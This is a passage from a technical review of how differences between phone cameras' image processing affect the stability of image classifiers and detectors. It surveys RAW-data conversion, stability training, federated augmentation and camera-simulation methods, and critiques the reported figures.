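Common conversion removes P and leaves S. If it reduces instability by 11.5%, S is 0.885 times the combined difference, so P² makes up 1 − 0.885², or about 22%, of the total variance. Processing alone would then cause √0.22, or about 47%, of the original instability. In the example with 15% instability, that is 7% of images. Removing the processing differences still lowers instability by less than 2 points, because most of the borderline images also flip for other reasons. The assumptions are crude, but the estimate shows why a small gain from common conversion doesn't mean that ISPs are harmless.

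### Two meanings of using RAW data

The results are compatible because the studies handled the RAW data differently. Hansen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues fed it directly to the network, so nothing corrected for each sensor's colour filters or brightness scale. Cidon and colleagues first converted it into ordinary-looking pictures.

| Input to the network | Sensor differences | Makers' choices | Result |
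|---|---|---|---|
| RAW data | remain | mostly absent | average losses of 31.7–56.4% (Kim and colleagues) |
| Each maker's finished picture | partly removed | present | average losses of 13.3–33.6% (Kim and colleagues) |
| Common conversion | partly removed | mostly absent | instability 11.5% lower than with finished pictures (Cidon and colleagues) |

The effect sizes in the table aren't comparable with each other. Kim and colleagues' networks were trained on images from a single phone, whereas Cidon and colleagues used a classifier trained on ImageNet, whose images come from a mixture of cameras. Loss of accuracy and instability are also different measures.

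If this explanation is right, RAW data should lose much of its disadvantage after a simple conversion that is the same for every sensor, even without the makers' ISPs. Two object detection studies from 2026 make it possible to check this.

### One brightness curve for five sensors

Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *RAWDET-7*, combined four existing datasets into one with about 25,000 training images from five sensors. The sensors record between 10 and 24 bits. To put them on one scale, Fatima and colleagues divide each reading X by the largest value its bit depth N allows:

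x = X/(2^N − 1)

They then keep x as it is (linear scaling), take its logarithm, or raise it to a learned power γ, and round the result to 4, 6 or 8 bits.

With linear scaling, training the PAA detector on all five sensors worked no better than training it only on the sensor it was tested on. With the power curve or with finished pictures, combined training usually helped, especially on the night photographs from a Nikon and a Sony camera. Every version of the combined dataset had the same extra images, so the amount of data can't explain why only some versions helped. Learning a separate γ for each sensor made little difference, so one shared curve was apparently enough for the detector to benefit from other sensors' data.

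The detector may have struggled with linearly scaled images because they had lost shadow detail, rather than because the sensors differed. The 24-bit sensor supplied about 65% of the training images, and rounding its linear readings to 8 bits turns the darkest 65,793 levels into zero.

This objection applies less to a test with a frozen model, because the test includes 12-bit images. MM-Grounding-DINO, a large detector trained on finished pictures, had a mean average precision of 7.5 on linear RAW data from the five sensors. Taking the logarithm raised this to 15.2, and combining the logarithm with a learned γ raised it to 20.1, compared with 18.8 on finished pictures. Training changed only γ, and none of the RAW versions had white balance or a colour matrix. Most of this model's difficulty with RAW data therefore came from the brightness scale, which one shared formula could correct.

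The comparison with finished pictures may make the RAW data look better than it is, however. The dataset from the 24-bit sensor didn't include finished pictures, so Fatima and colleagues made their own, using grey-world white balance and an exponent of 0.09 chosen by trial and error. A manufacturer's ISP might have produced better pictures.

### A processor that sets itself from the image

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, trained detectors on linear RAW images and then shifted the colour temperature, exposure or bit depth of the test images. Each shift sharply reduced precision. Colour temperature and exposure can change without a change of camera, so a network that works directly on RAW data may fail even on the sensor it was trained on when the lighting changes.

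Their remedy is a small module in front of the detector. It reads the distribution of brightness in each colour channel and predicts a correction for every image:

output = D·(I + A)·g(RAW)

Here g is a brightness curve for each channel, D multiplies each channel by a gain between 0.37 and 2.72, I is the identity matrix, and A mixes in up to 5% of the other channels. D and A can vary across the picture. The module is in effect a small ISP with tone mapping, white balance and colour correction, but its settings come from the image instead of a sensor calibration. It emphasises gains over mixing because, according to Liu and colleagues, the gains needed can vary by a factor of three or more between lights and sensors, while the mixing between channels is a correction of at most 10 to 20%.

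They trained and tested detectors on two collections of real photographs from several sensors. Multi-RAW contains photographs from an astronomy camera and from Huawei, Apple and OnePlus phones. The table gives average precision at 50% overlap.

| Processing of the RAW data | PASCAL RAW and LOD | Multi-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 60.6 | 25.4 |
| RAW-Adapter | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Dark-ISP | 64.2 | 26.0 |
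| *RAWild* module | 68.7 | 35.3 |

All three trainable processors helped on the first collection, as the explanation predicts. On the more varied one, only the *RAWild* module made a clear difference. The comparison leaves out images processed by the cameras' own ISPs, so it doesn't show whether those ISPs would have done as well. It also mostly tests the detectors on sensors they had trained on. Images from the OnePlus phone appear only in the test set, but they aren't scored separately.

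When Liu and colleagues trained and tested on one dataset at a time, detectors scored higher on finished pictures than on linear RAW data in every comparison at 50% overlap. On the 24-bit driving scenes of the ROD dataset, for instance, a detector with a ResNet-50 scored 41.8 on finished pictures and 30.4 on linear data. So linear RAW data can be a poor input even when the camera stays the same, which may explain some of the losses that Hansen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues' detectors were pretrained on finished pictures, which probably widened the gap. Li and Li trained theirs from scratch and found almost no difference in a similar comparison.

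### How much the colour filters matter

Cui and colleagues came closest to changing only the sensor's response to colour. They used a network to make the Nikon RAW images in PASCAL RAW resemble RAW images from an iPhone X and a Samsung Galaxy S9. A detector trained on the original Nikon images scored 87.7 on Nikon images, 87.2 on the imitation iPhone images and 87.5 on the imitation Samsung images.

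Outlining objects was more sensitive, with losses of about 3 and 9 points. Those figures also come from translated images, not photographs taken with different phones, and translation may miss some real differences between sensors. Even so, the tiny losses in detection suggest that colour filters are often a smaller problem than exposure, black level and the brightness scale, which software can correct without detailed knowledge of the sensor.

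Training on images from many sensors is an alternative to conversion, at least in good light. Liu and colleagues also simulated many sensors from the daytime photographs of PASCAL RAW, using the measured colour responses of 28 cameras. Detectors trained on these images scored 89.2 with linear RAW data and 89.5 with the *RAWild* module. On a simulated version of the low-light LOD photographs, the scores were 53.1 and 66.5, so varied training data was not enough in low light.

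None of these studies compares converting RAW files with one shared program to using the makers' own ISPs on more than two phones. Kim and colleagues' public dataset would allow this comparison, since it has RAW data and finished pictures of the same scenes from nine phones. Someone could convert all the RAW files with one program, train a model on one phone's pictures, test it on the other phones' pictures, and compare the losses with the 19.4% loss for finished pictures.

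## Training one model to tolerate many processors

Common conversion requires RAW files and helped only slightly, so most app developers have to work on the model instead. Stability training adds a loss that penalises the model for giving different outputs for two versions of the same training image. Developers can't collect photos from every phone, but they can generate the second version with software.

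### A separate loss for disagreement

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, developed the method for images on the web, where compression, resizing and cropping can change a network's output even if people see no difference. In one of their examples, a classifier's score for "fox" was 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next. The training loss is

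L = L₀(x) + α·Lₛ(x, x′)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered copy. L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, Lₛ measures how much the two outputs differ, and α sets the weight of Lₛ. Cidon and colleagues adapted the method to phones and tried two forms of Lₛ:

relative entropy: Lₛ = Σ P(y|x)·log(P(y|x)/P(y|x′))
embedding distance: Lₛ = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

The sum runs over all classes y, and P is the probability the model gives each one. The embedding f is the list of numbers that enters the network's last layer. Suppose the model gives one photo 60% for "wine bottle" and 40% for "beer bottle", and gives the other photo the reverse. The relative entropy is then 0.6·log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.08. It would be zero if the probabilities matched, even if both predictions were wrong, because only L₀ uses the correct label. The embedding distance is stricter, since different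 embeddings can produce the same probabilities.

Stability training applies L₀ only to the original image, whereas ordinary data augmentation also trains the model to classify the altered copies. When Zheng and colleagues added noisy copies to the training data for an image-ranking network, its score fell from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with stronger noise. Stability training instead raised the score slightly, from 7,312 to 7,368. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on heavily compressed JPEGs (quality 10) from 61.1% to 67.9% and hardly changed accuracy on the originals. At quality 50, the gain was only 0.6 points.

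Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared the two approaches on distortions that the networks had not seen in training. They trained networks on images that had been shrunk and enlarged again, then tested them on JPEG-compressed images. Even the best network trained with augmentation did nearly 10% worse than one with no special training, while stability training didn't reduce performance. Training on noise-like distortions didn't help with rotated images. None of the distortions changed colour or tone, so we can't tell from these experiments whether training on noise prepares a model for another phone's white balance.

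### Four sources for the second image

Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned their MobileNetV2 on the Samsung Galaxy S10's photos of the monitor, then measured instability between the Samsung and the iPhone XR. The second image came from one of four sources:

- Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each pixel of the Samsung photo.
- Distortion, which randomly changes the photo's hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality, as a rough imitation of another phone's ISP.
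- A paired photo, which the iPhone took of the same picture on the monitor.
- Ten photos per class, a small iPhone collection from which the training picks a photo of the same kind of object, though not necessarily the same object.

The table shows instability after fine-tuning.

| Second image | Embedding distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
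| Gaussian noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Distortion | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Ten photos per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Paired photo | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The network for the embedding distance has an extra layer, which may be why the two results for ordinary fine-tuning differ.

Paired photos gave the best result with the embedding distance but hardly helped with relative entropy, possibly because relative entropy treats one image as the reference and neither phone's photo is more correct than the other. Cidon and colleagues used relative entropy in only one direction. Laermann and colleagues had a similar problem with rotated images and got better results by averaging both directions.

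The 4.52% is the most relevant result for a consumer app because the training used no iPhone photos. Ten photos per class is only 50 photos for five classes, but a model with 1,000 classes would need 10,000 photos from each new phone.

The reported percentages make the differences between the methods look more certain than they are. The values in the table differ by multiples of about 0.3 percentage points, which would fit a test set of only about 330 images. If so, 3.91% is 13 unstable images, 4.22% is 14, 4.52% is 15 and 7.22% is 24. Cidon and colleagues also chose α and the noise strength by trying many values, and don't say whether they used separate images for this. All eight versions of stability training beat ordinary fine-tuning, so the method probably helps, but the results don't establish which source is best. Imitating an ISP was no better than plain noise with one loss, and perhaps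 one image better with the other.

Two controls are also missing. One would use the same distortions as ordinary augmentation, and the other would simply add the labelled iPhone photos to the training set. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the stability loss and how much from the more varied images.

### What the 75% reduction compares

Cidon and colleagues' abstract puts the reduction in instability at 75%, without naming a baseline. Eyal Cidon's thesis, *Improving the robustness and accuracy of deep learning deployment on edge devices* (2021), repeats the figure, again with no baseline in its abstract. It can't be ordinary fine-tuning, because the reductions would then be much smaller:

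paired photos: 1 − 3.91/7.22 = 46%
distortion: 1 − 4.52/6.62 = 32%

If 3.91% is a 75% reduction, instability started at 3.91/0.25, or about 15.6%. This is within the 14 to 17% that Cidon and colleagues measured with the original model, before any fine-tuning, so the headline figure is probably a comparison of the best fine-tuned model with the original. If so, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 8.4 points of the 11.7-point drop, and stability training for the other 3.3.

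The 14 to 17% figure also covers five phones, while the 3.91% covers only two, so comparing them would exaggerate the improvement. The paper charts the original model's instability for just the Samsung and the iPhone but doesn't give the number.

Ordinary fine-tuning probably helped so much because it trained the model on the test's five classes and on photos of a monitor. A model better trained for its task classifies fewer images by a narrow margin. Without photos from the other phone, a developer whose model is already fine-tuned for its task should therefore expect a reduction closer to 32% than to 75%.

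### Accepting any of three answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and show its three most likely classes instead of one. When Cidon and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top three, accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30%. These are probably relative changes, so an instability of 15% would fall to about 10.5%.

The model is no more consistent than before, but a switch between first and second place no longer matters, though one between third and fourth still does. This works for photo search or an app that suggests labels, where users have to look through more results, but not for a self-service checkout that has to charge for one product.

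### Random colours in federated learning

HeteroSwitch, the training method that Kim and colleagues tested on their nine phones, also varies the images during training. In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of phones and averages the versions they send back. HeteroSwitch changes what happens on each phone:

1. The phone measures the model's loss on its own photos before training.
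2. If this loss is lower than a running average of training losses from earlier rounds, the phone randomly changes the white balance and tone of its photos. It also averages the model's weights over all the training steps.
3. If the loss during training is also below the running average, the phone returns the averaged weights. Otherwise it returns the final ones.

The random changes are

(R, G, B) → (r₁R, r₂G, r₃B)
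image → image^γ

with r₁, r₂, r₃ and γ each drawn evenly from the range 1 − d to 1 + d. If d is 0.3, for example, a neutral grey of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) can become a bluish (0.35, 0.5, 0.65), and the change in tone alone can move a value of 0.5 to anywhere between 0.41 and 0.62.

Kim and colleagues treat a low loss on a phone's photos as a sign of bias, because it suggests that the model already fits them well. They apply the random changes to those photos. When a phone's processing is unfamiliar to the model, they leave its photos unchanged so the model can learn what they look like. The test is rough because the loss can also be low when the photos are easy.

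The table gives results for a MobileNetV3. The variance is the variance of accuracy across phones, in squared percentage points.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Variance | Worst phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 64.01% | 8.63 | 61.17% |
| Random colour and tone on every phone | 66.81% | 2.58 | 63.83% |
| The same plus weight averaging on every phone | 66.29% | 2.74 | 64.50% |
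| HeteroSwitch | 67.38% | 1.77 | 64.71% |

HeteroSwitch lowered the variance by 79.5%, so the standard deviation fell from about 2.9 to 1.3 points. Random colour and tone changes alone lowered the variance by 70%. These changes take only a few lines of code, and a developer could get most of the benefit from them without the switching or weight averaging.

The scores for the worst phone probably come from separate tests in which the model had not trained on that phone. Kim and colleagues describe them as a measure of performance on unseen devices. Also, for another network, SqueezeNet, the "worst" score (8.75%) is higher than the average (8.33%), which would be impossible if both came from the same test. If the tests were separate, HeteroSwitch added about 3.5 points on an unfamiliar phone.

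Making accuracy more even across phones can also lower the average. With ShuffleNet, the variance fell from 10.92 to 4.24, and average accuracy fell from 67.09% to 64.76%. Variance also doesn't measure instability, because phones with equal accuracy can still fail on different images.

### Why the gain was smaller on FLAIR

Kim and colleagues also tested HeteroSwitch on *FLAIR*, a much larger collection of ordinary photographs that Song, Granqvist and Talwar (2022) assembled from Flickr. It has 429,078 images from 51,414 users and, according to Kim and colleagues, more than a thousand types of device. The variance fell by only 6.3%, from 265.79 to 249.02, and average precision barely changed, from 47.72% to 47.80%.

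The most likely reason is that the two datasets vary in different ways. The nine phones photographed the same pictures on a monitor, so nearly all the variance came from the phones. Flickr users photograph different subjects, and some of FLAIR's labels are rare. If owners of one phone model often photograph things that the network misclassifies, that phone gets a low score regardless of its ISP. Scores for devices with few photos also vary by chance. Random white balance can't correct for differences in subject or for chance.

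By a rough calculation, the two results could be compatible. On FLAIR, the variance fell by 16.8. If HeteroSwitch again removed 79.5% of the variance that comes from the devices, the devices contributed 16.8/0.795, or about 21, which is 8% of the total, though nobody has measured their real share.

Another possible reason is that random white balance and gamma don't cover all the differences among a thousand devices, which also vary in denoising, local tone mapping and burst merging. A test with artificial devices partly supports this. Kim and colleagues applied ten settings of contrast, brightness, saturation and hue to CIFAR-100 images, and HeteroSwitch lowered the variance by 43.9%. If it removed the same share of the device variance on FLAIR, devices would account for about 14% of the total. By either estimate, most of the differences in accuracy between FLAIR's devices would have causes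 other than the camera.

### More realistic simulated cameras

Cidon et al. and Kim et al. used simple random changes. Newer methods base the changes on measurements or follow the physics of a camera more closely.

*SimWeaver* (2026), a method for training robots in simulation, measures how much cameras of the same model differ. Three D435i cameras with identical settings had colour casts that differed by up to about 39 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The red channel of one camera also drifted by 29 steps within five seconds, and calibration before deployment could not have prevented this. The training therefore uses random brightness and hue changes large enough to cover the measured differences. An experiment without the colour changes showed that the robots needed them to work outside the simulation. Differences like these also limit what a phone developer can learn from testing a single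 unit of each model.

The order of the steps matters too. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026), a study of plant detection, starts from computer-generated scenes that keep the full range of brightness. For each training copy, it simulates the camera's exposure and white balance before reducing the image to 8 bits, and adds effects such as noise, sharpening, dark corners and JPEG compression. It also fits the strength of these effects to data instead of setting it by hand. A developer who starts from finished photos can't imitate exposure as well, because darkening an overexposed area doesn't restore the detail lost to clipping.

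To simulate sensors for RAW detectors, Liu and colleagues vary the colour response, the colour temperature of the light from 2,500 to 20,000 kelvin, and the exposure from an eighth to eight times the original. They also add small errors in the black level and round the values to between 10 and 16 bits. These changes don't move any objects, so the labelled boxes stay valid. On a simulated version of the ROD driving scenes, their detector scored 42.9, compared with 35.0 for one that used linear RAW data. The training and test images came from the same simulator, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform with a real camera it wasn't trained on.

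### Results on unseen devices

Tests with real unseen cameras are less encouraging. UniISP, by Li and colleagues, lost about 6 points on an unseen camera and scored 32.1, slightly below the 34.2 of a detector trained on plain RAW data from that camera.

Good results on one phone don't guarantee good results on another, either. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* compares two versions of a model that classifies how cloudy water is, one given the full image and the other only a crop of the target. The two had similar scores on the Samsung phone used for training, but the cropped version did much worse on photos of the same samples from a Huawei phone.

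More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that even datasets with millions of images are highly unbalanced in their camera settings, and that models trained on billions of images were still sensitive to small changes in those settings.

A few photos from the new device may help more. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a paper on enhancing phone photos, notes that companies commonly train a separate model for each device and that one model for all ISPs "remains challenging". When a model trained on photos from an OPPO phone was fine-tuned on 60 iPhone images, the similarity of its output to reference photos rose from 20.6 to 25.4 dB. Enhancement is a different task from recognition, but Cidon and colleagues used a similar number of iPhone photos, 50, in their test with ten per class.

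### Adapting when the camera takes the photo

Some methods correct or replace the input instead of retraining the model. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) compares training on many colours of light to running a white-balance network on each picture first. The correction adds computation to every prediction, but it can work with a model that the developer can't retrain.

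Other methods choose the camera settings. Baek and colleagues' method has the camera try several settings and keeps the photo on which the model is most confident. Im and colleagues' voting method also runs the model on altered copies of each photo and counts only its most certain predictions. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Baek and colleagues call their method camera-agnostic because it needs to know only which settings a camera offers, though they note that performance may vary with the hardware. Tests of both methods varied the exposure and lighting but not the make of phone. Confidence may also be a poor guide to differences between phones, since Cidon and colleagues found that right and wrong predictions for unstable images had almost the same confidence. Both methods need time to take extra photos, and they need to control the exposure, which not every phone lets apps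 do.

### Deliberate manipulation

People can also exploit differences between cameras on purpose. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) shows that small changes to an image can mislead a classifier when one ISP processes it but not when others do, because each ISP turns the same altered input into a different picture. Changes designed for one of two software ISPs tended to work on the other as well, but not on hardware ISPs. A security test with one phone therefore can't establish that a model is safe on another. Random colour changes and noise in training imitate accidental differences, so a model that tolerates many processors may still be vulnerable to an image designed for one of them.
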